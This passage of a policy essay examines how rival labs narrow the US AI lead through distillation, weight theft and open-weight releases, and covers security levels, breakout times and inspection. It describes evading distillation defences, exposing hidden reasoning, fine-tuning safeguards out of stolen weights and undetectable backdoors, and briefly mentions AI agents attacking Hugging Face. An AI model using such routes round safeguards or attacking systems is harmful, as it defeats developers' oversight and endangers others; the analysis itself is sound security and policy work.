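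A follower can also use the stronger model in less direct ways. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes developers who use it to write new exercises, clean up their data, or grade the student model's answers. Grading matters more as the tasks get harder. Any program can check a sum, but it takes a very capable model to judge whether a large piece of software has been translated correctly into another programming language. Interconnected describes all this as mainly a data strategy, a quick way for some laboratories to make up for a lack of good training material.

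### What a student learns

Early results were discouraging. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought the imitations were nearly as good as the original, but the models had learned ChatGPT's style much more than its abilities. On tests of facts, programming and problem solving, they closed little or none of the gap on tasks that their training data did not cover well.

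Distillation worked better once teacher models began to write out long chains of reasoning. DeepSeek distilled R1 into several sizes of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Epoch AI reports the scores on three tests: AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school pupils; MATH, an older set of competition problems; and GPQA Diamond, a set of postgraduate-level science questions.

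| Model | Weights in use at each step | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

How well distillation works depends on the benchmark. On MATH, a student with a fifth of the teacher's active weights scores within five points of the teacher, and Ho calculates that distillation saved several orders of magnitude of compute. On GPQA, the saving was only several-fold, and even the largest student scored nine points below the teacher. GPQA's science questions probably draw more on general knowledge, which a student cannot learn from a collection of worked solutions. OpenAI's small "mini" models, which learn from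 its larger ones, have the same weakness.

Broader comparisons suggest savings of several times. Olmo 3, from the American non-profit Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, though distillation was only part of its recipe. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. Ho admits that these cases measure different savings, some in data and others in weights, and he would be surprised if a student model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities.

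The R1 experiment probably also overstates what a rival could do, because DeepSeek owned the teacher model and had all its reasoning. A company distilling a closed American model usually gets only the answer and, at most, a summary of the reasoning.

Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute, who worked on Olmo 3, gives another reason for caution in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. The best models now need large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the student has to generate its own attempts, rather than use another model's, to learn where its own choices lead. Generating these attempts takes most of the compute in this training, so a follower still needs the chips and the environments. The Frontier Model Forum, a joint body of the leading AI companies, likewise says that the gain from distillation depends partly on how much compute the student's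 developer has.

Copying the text is not straightforward either. Lambert reports many cases in which training on a particular teacher model's answers unexpectedly made the student model worse, for reasons that are hard to predict. He says Chinese laboratories have had to become good at distillation, which is a research skill of its own.

### What the American companies have reported

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, in breach of its terms of service. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax's exchanges were mostly about programming and the use of software tools. OpenAI and Google have also reported distillation by Chinese companies or in China, but in less detail.

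Anthropic's September figures were much larger than its February ones. Five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages in five months, according to the Hindustan Times. Alibaba accounted for 151 million of them, in a campaign aimed at software engineering and long tasks. One company dominated each total, MiniMax with about four-fifths in February and Alibaba with slightly more in September, so most of the companies Anthropic named had collected far less than the totals suggest.

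Lambert estimates from the February numbers that Moonshot and MiniMax together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 per exchange. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion to distil R1 into its student models. Lambert agrees that the amount Moonshot and MiniMax collected could meaningfully improve the later stages of a model's training, but he considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges barely a substantive experiment. On his assumption, those exchanges would contain 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens, not so far below what the R1 students needed, though some of them only asked Claude to grade other answers or to rewrite politically sensitive ones.

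Anthropic is an interested party, since it competes with these companies and has campaigned for tighter chip controls and measures to disrupt distillation as ways to keep an American lead. Outsiders cannot check its counts or attributions. The American government, which is also a party to the rivalry, has endorsed the accusation. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that on 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA said Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from American models through "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation.

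A team led by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences prompted Chinese models with questions about their origins and ranked them by how strongly the answers suggested distillation. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, reports that answers from Alibaba's Qwen-Max identified it as Claude, and answers from DeepSeek-V3 named OpenAI as its creator. These answers are only suggestive, because the internet is full of chatbot-written text, and a model trained on it could pick up the wrong name without deliberate distillation.

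Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress, according to Tom's Hardware. A memo from Fudan University (2026) says that Anthropic turned a dispute over its terms of service into a national security issue and used it to justify American chip controls. Few Chinese researchers consider distillation unethical, the Hindustan Times reports, since American companies trained their own models on material they took freely from the internet.

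Distillation is also normal. Anthropic calls it "widely used and legitimate" and, like other developers, makes its smaller models this way. OpenAI sells tools for it. Anthropic objects to competitors distilling its models without permission, through false accounts. That is a reasonable objection for a business to make, but it has no bearing on whether distillation accounts for China's progress. Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan, seems to agree with the accusers that it does. CNAS quotes him as saying that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts."

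### How much of the lag it explains

IFP's estimate is the most explicit attempt to divide the lag by cause. IFP starts with the 13-month lag that compute alone implies, then uses the R1 results and the little other evidence available to estimate that a follower can recover about six and a half months of it by distilling. 80,000 Hours expresses the same result as having four times the chips. The two figures are consistent because the 13 months correspond to four doublings of compute, and half of that is two doublings, or a factor of four. The remaining gap of about six and a half months is close to what Epoch AI measures.

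The match is less reassuring than it looks because it depends on the measured lag and the compute ratio of 16. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the measured lag to account for the time American companies hold their models back. That would make the true lag nine months and leave only four of the 13 months for distillation and every other kind of copying. For distillation to still account for six and a half months, compute alone would have to imply a lead of more than 15. With the ten-fold ratio that Ho uses, compute implies a lead of 11 months, so even the measured lag of seven months leaves only about four.

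The evidence for the six-and-a-half-month estimate is also thin. It rests partly on small models distilled from R1, whose full reasoning was visible, and the measured savings ranged from several-fold to more than a hundred-fold depending on the test. Ho's guess that distillation narrows a ten-fold gap "several times" agrees with IFP's factor of four, but he also relied on those distilled models, so the agreement adds little support.

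Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington has a lower estimate. He thinks a gap of three to six months could almost double without distillation, so distillation may contribute nearly three to six months. ChinaTalk suspects that the total American contribution exceeds six and a half months, because followers also benefit from cheaper data, research gossip and theft.

Lambert doesn't think distillation is crucial in the later stages of Chinese training, or that anybody can easily estimate how many months it saves. DeepSeek is probably the best evidence for his view. Anthropic caught it collecting only 150,000 exchanges, and two months later DeepSeek released V4 Pro, then the strongest Chinese model CAISI had tested. MiniMax had collected almost ninety times as much. DeepSeek may also have used other American models. OpenAI accuses it of distilling from ChatGPT's models,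 and companies report only the activity they detect. Still, if collected data were the main factor, we would expect the company that collected the most to have the best model.

CNAS instead argues from companies' behaviour: these are capable companies in a fiercely competitive market, and they would be making "a remarkable strategic error" if distillation weren't worthwhile. Their use of distillation shows that it is worth its price to them, but a modest benefit would be enough for that, because the price is low. Lambert points out that building a data centre is an enormous commitment, while anyone can pay for a model's answers as they go.

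A proper test of how much distillation helps would train the same model with and without the distilled data. CNAS notes that this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars at full scale, and that outsiders have neither the Chinese companies' models nor their data. Chinese models do better on programming and science than on abstract puzzles, but that doesn't settle the question either. Those skills might be easier to distil, or the companies might just be using their scarce chips on the skills customers want.

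ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, may be running the closest thing to an experiment on how much distillation helps followers. In July 2026 its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff to stop distilling other companies' models, and he acknowledged that the company was falling behind as a result. His account is more credible because he was in a position to know and the admission was unflattering. But it is one company's impression, and he gave no figure for how far the company had fallen behind.

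### Whether a copier can overtake

Zhang's reason, as the Chinese outlet LatePost paraphrased it, was that distillation would at best let ByteDance keep closing the gap and would make it hard to get ahead. The Information reported a different motive, fear of the White House. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* compares this with the Soviet computer industry, which copied American chips exactly and never caught up. Copying had worked for the Soviet bomb because a 1945 design still made an effective weapon in 1949, whereas a four-year-old chip design would have been worth little.

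Lambert thinks the limit is less strict than that, because students sometimes outperform their teachers. Anthropic's mid-sized model, Sonnet, once outperformed its larger model, Opus, after learning largely from it. He considers it unlikely, but not impossible, that Chinese models will overtake American ones this way. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft and has expensive models to sell, is more dismissive. In Semafor's *Mustafa Suleyman’s case against open-source AI shortcuts*, he says distilled models are "stuffed" with "somebody else's knowledge" and that Microsoft is building its own models without any. The article adds that distilled models will eventually fall behind across a wide range of general tasks, even if they do well at specific ones.

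### What the developers are doing about it

Distillation depends on collecting the stronger model's answers, so developers can show less, detect the people collecting them, or make collecting more expensive. Together, Anthropic and OpenAI are doing all three. Both now hide their models' full reasoning and run classifiers, small models that flag suspicious requests. Both also moved to close a flaw, found in August 2026, that had exposed the hidden reasoning. Anthropic has begun charging for requests that Claude refuses, so that failed attempts cost money too.

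Anthropic says early evidence suggests that these measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%. OpenAI says the people it employs to attack its defences used to recover hidden reasoning 54% of the time and now do so less than 1% of the time. Both companies are reporting on their own defences, and Anthropic can measure only the collection it detects, so a distiller who has learned to avoid detection would look the same as one who has given up.

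Even a true cut of 90% might leave distillers with a lot of data. It would reduce the 180 million messages in the September report to 18 million, which is still more than the February total. A 99% cut would leave 1.8 million, and DeepSeek used only 800,000 examples to raise one small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%. Each message is less useful without the reasoning, so this comparison overstates what distillers still have.

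Hiding the reasoning helps most when the reasoning is what a distiller wants, as with a mathematics problem whose answer is a single number. It helps much less with programming, because a customer who pays Claude to repair software has to receive the repaired code and see the actions the model took. A rival can check the code by running it and train on whatever works. Anthropic's reports suggest that Chinese companies have mostly targeted programming.

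There are other reasons to expect the effect to fade. Anthropic itself expects that "attackers will find ways around these safeguards." Customers also reach American models through cloud companies that promise them privacy, so no single company sees all the traffic. And once one Chinese developer has distilled a skill into an open-weight model, the others can learn it from that model without using an American one.

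Developers could stop selling general access to their best models and offer them only inside their own products. Lambert doubts that any leading laboratory will do this soon, because so much of their business is letting other companies build on the models. The present measures might already cost Anthropic about 5 to 7% of its revenue, which is at least a sign that it takes the problem seriously, however many months are actually at stake.

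In principle, the lag should now grow if IFP is right and stay about the same if Lambert is. But the United States tightened its rules on renting out chips in the same autumn, and Tom's Hardware cites reports that Z.ai has postponed releases for lack of chips while DeepSeek is struggling with the hidden reasoning. If Chinese models do fall further behind in 2027, it will be hard to tell whether the chip shortage or the hidden reasoning was responsible.

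## What changes when a finished model can be copied?

Distillation teaches a weaker model part of what a stronger one can do, but the follower still has to train that model. Copying the stronger model's weights lets a rival skip the training, because the weights are the finished model. The Soviet Union had no such shortcut, because even after its spies obtained a description of a working bomb, it still had to produce the plutonium.

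### How long a copy takes

The size of a model's files is the number of weights multiplied by the bytes each weight takes up. A trillion weights at one byte each come to 10¹² bytes, or one terabyte. A byte is eight bits, so over a connection that carries one gigabit (10⁹ bits) a second, copying them takes

8 × 10¹² / 10⁹ = 8,000 seconds

which is a little over two hours. Storing each weight in two bytes would double the time, and a connection ten times as fast would cut it to 13 minutes.

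Limiting how fast data can leave can also help the defender. If the computers holding the weights could send out no more than one megabit a second, the copy would take 93 days, and someone would have a good chance of noticing. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), on which later work in this field builds, lists the size of frontier models as an advantage for their owners, since large transfers are easier to monitor or prevent. The experts RAND consulted disagreed about caps on outgoing data. Some thought them extremely useful, while others thought they would not work and would badly hamper ordinary use, since a company that sells answers has to send data out all day.

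### What the copy leaves out

RAND cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of 2023, and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A rival starting from nothing would also need the data and the methods. Someone with the weights needs only the model's architecture, the plan of how its calculations connect, and chips to run it. A thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights, and in 2024 RAND put the cost of running the model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

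At that price, a chip shortage hardly restrains a single user. When AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on a simulated company network, they allowed it up to 100 million tokens per attempt, which would cost under $500 at RAND's rate. Kimi K3 may cost more or less to run than the models RAND had in mind, but probably not so much more that a criminal couldn't afford it.

A country that wants to use a copied model throughout its economy and armed forces also needs enough chips to run it. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' China committee, wrote to five AI companies in late September 2026 that China could wipe out the American lead with one click by stealing advanced weights, according to Alper's Reuters report, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, calls the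 lead "functionally illusory" if other states can take it overnight. But Parrack also estimates that the United States has about nine times as much compute as China, so with equal models it could still run about nine times as many copies. If China put half its chips into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 8.5 units of compute left to China's 0.5, or 17 times as much. Estimates of the national ratio vary, and a lower one would shrink the American advantage without removing it.

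A copy also leaves out most of the method. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from RAND, distinguishes stolen weights, which can be used at once, from stolen methods, which help a thief build one model after another. Its example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Anyone who had learned the technique before its publication could have improved every language model they trained afterwards. Soviet spies stole methods, whereas a thief who takes weights gets mostly the product, although the weights can reveal some of the techniques behind it.

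Methods are harder to protect than a finished model because many are small enough to remember. Experts at a workshop held by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that even an idea as important as the transformer's central mechanism could leak through an overheard phone call. But a method is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it, so stolen methods are dangerous mainly when strong rivals get them.

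The copy does not include the next model either. Suppose a follower seven months behind steals the leader's newest model. The follower's lag drops to zero that day, then grows again as the leader trains successors. The theft gains the follower about seven months of progress, or somewhat more if the leader had not yet released the model. The stolen model would probably also speed up the follower's own research, which could make the gain last longer. The follower could distill the model without false accounts or limits on questions, and would see all the reasoning that American companies now hide.

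### What it takes to guard the weights

RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. It sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and defined a security level (SL) for each, meaning the protection that should stop that class.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Effort they can make |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person for several days, up to $1,000 |
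| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person for several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten people for several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies, in their routine operations | 100 people for a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people for years, up to $1 billion |

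RAND groups insiders with criminal gangs because defending against either takes about the same investment. Insiders have far less money than a gang, but they already have access.

The lower levels are mostly good practice that many companies already follow. At SL3, a company keeps the weights in a few central places, lets staff work with them only through software that makes copying difficult, and has two independent layers of defence so that one failure does not expose the weights. SL4 requires four layers and SL5 requires eight. At SL5, the weights sit on a network with no outside connection, except for the copies that serve customers.

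Those copies are the main difficulty, because companies earn money by letting requests from the internet reach their models. RAND judged that SL5, the level of security needed to protect an internet-connected model against the most capable states, was "currently not possible". It thought the missing measures might take about five years to develop, until 2029, and expected companies to need help from national security agencies.

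The experts agreed about the first two levels but much less about the last two. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state's best effort. Some also insisted that at most a few dozen people should have access to the weights, while others considered cutting access that far unnecessary or unworkable. The top of the scale is therefore a rough guide to what might work.

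### Security since 2024

When the study came out, one of its writers, Sella Nevo, thought it "eminently plausible" that AI models would matter greatly to national security within two years, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. That was a good forecast, since a little under two years later, in April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and judged its hacking skills too dangerous for a public release.

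Most companies' defences seem to fall well short of what RAND recommended for protection against states. The newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies at about SL3. Rosen and Covino rate them lower in *After Mythos*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and consider most of them vulnerable to highly capable criminals as well as to states. Companies cannot responsibly publish the details of their defences, so outsiders cannot easily tell which assessment is more accurate.

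In *Security*, a 2025 talk on data centres, Thiergart described a task force of about 40 people that aimed to give American laboratories the option of SL5 by mid-2028. The group has since grown to more than 50 people, including decision-makers at AI companies, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. In May 2026 it released a first version of its security requirements for AI data centres, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, wants the government to make SL5 a national project.

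*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls protection against the strongest adversaries one of the hardest problems in AI security and recommends developing hardware that protects model weights. It warns that a thief could erase "potentially years of technological advantage". The loss would be months rather than years, judging by the usual lag between American and Chinese models.

Companies might not adopt SL5 even once it became available. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the equivalent level for protecting methods would ban remote work, restrict researchers' travel and perhaps house them on site. The bomb's designers lived under similar restrictions at Los Alamos, and Fuchs and Hall still got secrets out. Some experts in both RAND studies doubted that the strictest measures would be worth the lost productivity.

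### What thieves are known to have taken

Alper reports that few cases of stolen weights have come to light. In 2024 RAND counted one leak of a model that was among the best at the time, and arguably a second. The news stories it cites concern a Meta model in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024, and neither leak looks like state espionage.

In two other incidents, intruders gained access to AI companies' systems but, as far as anyone has reported, did not get the weights. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and took private information about its technology. In April 2026 an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview on the day of its limited release. That is alarming because Anthropic had withheld the model from the public, but using a model through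 its developer's systems is much less serious than taking the weights, since the developer can cut off access.

*US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the warning American agencies issued in September 2026 was about distillation, which a company can do with only a customer's access.

The short list of known thefts is weak evidence that weights are safe. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and most intrusions by advanced groups go on for years before anyone discovers them. The United States identified Fuchs only after the Soviet test. Khanna's letters asked the companies to describe their defences and report all known attempts by hostile actors to reach their weights, but even complete answers would leave out attempts that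 nobody had noticed.

### Publishing the weights

Some developers publish their models' weights. Moonshot planned to release Kimi K3's weights on 27 July 2026, eleven days after announcing the model, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead*. The model cost 40% less to use than Claude Opus 4.8. Once the weights were published, companies and governments would be able to adapt it and run it on their own systems.

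A few days before the planned release, the British and American institutes reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not block attacks. Moonshot had until the release to fix this for everyone who would download the model.

After an open release, a developer can no longer log requests to see how people use the model. It also cannot fix a flaw for everyone at once, as it could by replacing a closed model on its own computers. Careful users may install a corrected version, but people who found the flaw useful will keep the old one.

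Safeguards are also easier to remove. Some are separate programs that check requests and answers on the developer's computers, so a copy of the weights may not include them. Others are part of the weights, but fine-tuning can remove them. As *AI Security Priorities* points out, a thief could fine-tune a stolen model in this way and distribute the result. One theft could therefore have the effect of an open release.

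Tests at release may also understate what a model can eventually do. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that small teams, or even individuals, can afford to make a public model more capable through further training, better instructions and better supporting software. AISI found that open models still trail closed ones at hacking, but it sees in them "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", as quoted in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

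Most of the leading Chinese developers publish their best models, and 80,000 Hours says this has made the models popular everywhere but hard to make money from. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. A joint investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee concluded that open release is a deliberate, state-funded Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent, and that the companies have begun to make money from it.

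That may be part of the explanation, but a company could also have ordinary business reasons for publishing weights. If it has too few chips to serve customers worldwide, it can let them run the model on their own. Foreign firms that would never send their data to a server in China may be willing to run a Chinese model on their own servers. Publishing weights can also help a little-known developer attract users from better-known rivals.

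### What open models are good for

The House committee reports that the American companies it investigated chose Chinese models because they were cheap, adaptable and close to the frontier in performance. It admits that no American open-weight model competes at the same price and quality. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, used Chinese models to help customers, write code and take inventory.

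Nearly all use of open models is probably of this kind. Nobody can measure it precisely because the developer sees none of it, and the committee complains that much of the use in the United States is hard to track. Global Times' *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026) cites Chinese industry experts who say that curbing the models would raise costs for American companies and consumers. The newspaper has an obvious interest in this claim, but the committee's own findings about price also support it.

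Open weights also let outsiders examine a model without its developer's permission, as CAISI did when it ran DeepSeek's model itself. But *America's Open-Model Paradox*, by the American investment firm Sequoia Capital, explains that the weights do not show what data a model learned from and cannot prove that it has no backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Ordinary testing can miss a backdoor, and later training does not always remove it. Sequoia Capital does not claim that any Chinese model has one, but it considers the risk unacceptable for defence, intelligence and critical infrastructure.

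Defenders benefit from open models too. Hugging Face, which hosts models for others to download, used open-weight models to defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July 2026. Closed models often refuse requests that involve hacking, and their safeguards cannot always distinguish defenders from attackers.

The other large benefit is independence from suppliers. The export control of June 2026 cut customers off from Anthropic's two best models, but nobody can cut off a customer who has already downloaded a model. That customer has only the downloaded version, though. Sequoia Capital argues that if Chinese developers stopped publishing models, products built on their existing ones would keep working but gradually fall behind. Many developers now have reason to worry about this, because the share of new adaptations of open models that started from Alibaba's Qwen models rose from 1%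 in January 2024 to 69% by February 2026.

Chinese models may not stay open. Sequoia Capital cites a Reuters report that Chinese authorities have discussed restricting foreign access to advanced models, including unreleased ones, but have announced no final policy. Leading American companies mostly sell access to their models and keep the weights, and Anthropic has limited even the access to Mythos Preview. Some smaller American developers are moving toward releasing their weights. One of them, Thinking Machines, trained its model Inkling from scratch and then refined it with data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

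Thinking Machines could legally learn from a Chinese model, while the makers of GPT and Claude forbid rivals from training on their models' answers. Sequoia Capital would like the American laboratories to sell the right to do so to approved companies in the United States and allied countries, perhaps only for models that are slightly behind the frontier and lack the most sensitive biological and hacking skills. Sequoia invests in AI companies, so it would probably profit from this. Some of the buyers would publish the weights of the models they trained, and nobody could recall those weights, just as nobody can recall Moonshot's.

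## Is there an AI counterpart to nuclear latency?

A country would need chips, electricity, data and skilled people to replace a downloaded open-weight model when it becomes outdated. A state that had all of these but had not trained a frontier model would be in something like the position of Japan, which could build nuclear weapons but has not. The comparison describes fairly well what such a state would own, but it is much weaker on what the state would gain, because AI keeps advancing and a model is worth little until people use it.

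### A proposal for Europe

Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026), in *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe’s AI Strategy*, call this position "AI latency". They think Europe cannot afford to compete at the frontier, and they cite an estimate that a fully independent European set of digital technologies would cost $300 billion and take ten years. But simply buying American AI would leave Europe with nothing to fall back on. They want Europe to be able to build a "good enough" model quickly if it loses access to the best ones. A group of willing countries would need:

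- a permanent laboratory that distils and adapts open-weight models, much as Singapore's state-backed SEA-LION programme adapts Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen;
- shared datasets and compute on European soil;
- people in Europe who know every stage of the work, from preparing data to safety testing;
- governments that are used to switching between models;
- an agreed trigger for starting a full-scale build, comparable to NATO's Article 5.

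Ward-Jackson and McBride take Japan as their clearest precedent, but the two kinds of latency would work differently. Japan's latency makes other governments worry about a Japanese bomb, whereas a European replacement for an American model would not alarm them. The replacement might discourage a cut-off by making it less effective, and it would limit the damage if one happened anyway, so it is closer to a strategic oil reserve than to a deterrent.

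The cut-off came a month after their article appeared. Less than two weeks before the cut-off, Anthropic had extended access to Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, 2026).

### How long a breakout would take

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction (2025)* borrows the term "breakout time" for AI. It means the time a country would need to develop dangerous capabilities, or to carry out certain AI activities, probably in breach of an agreement. The training part of it is easy to calculate:

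training time = total operations / (number of chips × effective operations per chip per second)

For the total, one can use Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI. Epoch AI lists it as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. For the speed, Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, give the peak of Nvidia's H100 chip as 989 trillion operations a second, and report 700 to 750 trillion in tests of one kind of calculation. Chips in a long run do worse, because they spend time waiting for data from one another. Assuming 400 trillion, or 4 × 10¹⁴, a state with 100,000 chips would need

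5 × 10²⁶ / (10⁵ × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 1.25 × 10⁷ seconds

which is about 145 days. With 20,000 chips, it would need about two years. If better algorithms cut the operations required to a third within a year, which is an assumption, the times would fall to 48 days and eight months.

These figures are only an illustration. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost about $490 million, at roughly $2 per chip-hour. That implies about 100 days on 100,000 chips, so the 145-day estimate may be too long. But the formula assumes that the data centre already exists and that the run works first time. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI (2026)*, the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre is around four months, and the fastest planned build of a gigawatt site is 12 months. Adding these construction times to the 145 days gives a breakout time of about nine to 17 months. A newcomer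 would also have to run many experiments first.

A state that started from an open-weight model could skip much of this, so the calculation matters mainly to a state that wants a better model than it can download or expects such models to stop being available.

### A target that moves

Japan's nuclear latency loses little value with age, but an AI-latent state has to keep up with advancing AI capabilities. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The table applies that growth to the same two stocks of chips, again assuming that algorithms become three times as efficient in a year and that the latent state learns the improvements.

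| Chips | Matching Grok 4 with its own methods | Matching Grok 4 a year later | Matching the largest run a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 145 days | 48 days | 2 years |
| 20,000 | 2 years | 8 months | 10 years |

A latent state becomes better able to build last year's model while falling further behind this year's. GPT-4 was the leading model of 2023, but Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculates that one site could repeat GPT-4's training more than 20 times a month by the end of 2025. A country that had preserved its ability to build GPT-4 would have gained little by doing so.

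Keeping the breakout time constant would be expensive. At the H100's original price of $44,000, 100,000 chips cost $4.4 billion. To stay 145 days from a frontier that grows fivefold a year, the state would need the equivalent of $22 billion of those chips after one year and $110 billion after two. Newer chips would reduce the cost, but Nvidia's leading chip of 2024 is only 2.3 times as fast as its leading chip of 2022.

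The opposite happens if the leading countries agree to stop. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between a leader and a follower six months behind, using numbers from an AI Futures Project scenario. The follower advances through its own research, at speed *a*, and by picking up the leader's ideas, which closes a share *δ* of the remaining gap *G* each month. If the leader halts and the follower secretly continues, then at constant speed it catches up after

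*T* = (1/*δ*) × ln(1 + *δG*/*a*)

months. With Gan's inputs, *T* is 12 months, twice the original lag, because the closer the follower gets, the less it has left to copy. But both countries keep acquiring chips during the pause, which raises *a*. In the full model, where research also speeds up as models improve, *T* falls to 8.6 months after a year of pause and 5.7 months after two, although neither side's models have changed. Inspectors who needed ten months to detect cheating would be in time at the beginning and too late a year later.

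The nuclear agreement with Iran dealt with this problem by limiting centrifuges as well as uranium. Under an AI agreement that froze models but did not limit chips, breakout times would shrink on their own. Gan's inputs are illustrative, and the model treats a temporary lead as valuable in itself. In the same simulation, the leader reaches the final milestone first even if it observes the full 36-month pause while the follower cheats.

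### No agreed finishing line

Iran's breakout time was the time it would need to produce a definite quantity of weapon-grade uranium, enough for one bomb. AI has no such quantity, so anyone drafting an agreement has to choose one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence (2025)* proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China limit the number of operations in a training run and check compliance by tracking chips.

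A limit on training compute gets weaker as algorithms improve, because a smaller run then gives the same capability. The number of models above a fixed limit can also grow quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the first model to use more than 10²⁶ operations appeared in February 2025, and projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030. IAEA inspectors could weigh Iran's uranium, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether a closed model exceeds a compute limit. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet anywhere between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations, a nine-fold range based partly on the company's remark that training cost a few tens of millions of dollars.

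Europe's trigger would be just as hard to agree on. Ward-Jackson and McBride suggest export restrictions, diverging regulations or a loss of access that affects critical sectors. The June cut-off would surely have counted, but Washington began to relax it after two weeks. At that point, a state that had started training on 100,000 chips on the day of the cut-off would still have had more than four months to go. Switching to an open-weight model would have helped much sooner.

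### What inspectors could count

AI chips are in some ways well suited to inspection, because training needs large numbers of them, usually in big buildings that use a lot of power. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), which reviews ways to verify AI agreements, suggests that inspectors could visit data centres to count chips, check them for tampering and install cameras.

But the count could miss many chips. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. That would buy about 68,000 H100s at their original price, two-thirds of the stock in the calculation above. A state can also train on chips it rents in another country, which its own total leaves out. These chips may be useless to a latent state, though, if it rents them from the government it is worried about. Downloaded weights are even harder to inspect than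 chips, because they are only files.

Inspecting the training itself would raise other difficulties. An article in War on the Rocks considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare all large training runs in advance. Additional checks might expose valuable information, but limiting that exposure would leave more doubt. A latent nuclear state can reassure its neighbours by opening its enrichment plants to inspection, whereas an AI-latent state would have to show what its chips are doing, and the same chips can train a model one week and answer customers' questions the next.

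A chip count would also be a poor guide to how soon a state could use its chips. Blablová and Rahman calculate that Huawei's Ascend processors could in theory perform 10²⁸ operations a year, enough for 20 training runs the size of Grok 4's. But dozens of Chinese developers share these chips, and much of the capacity goes to running models. Pruet and colleagues suggest measuring "Compute Mobilization Latency", the time from a government's decision to use a country's compute for a national purpose until that compute is ready. This is probably the closest existing AI measure to breakout time, though they don't estimate it for any country.

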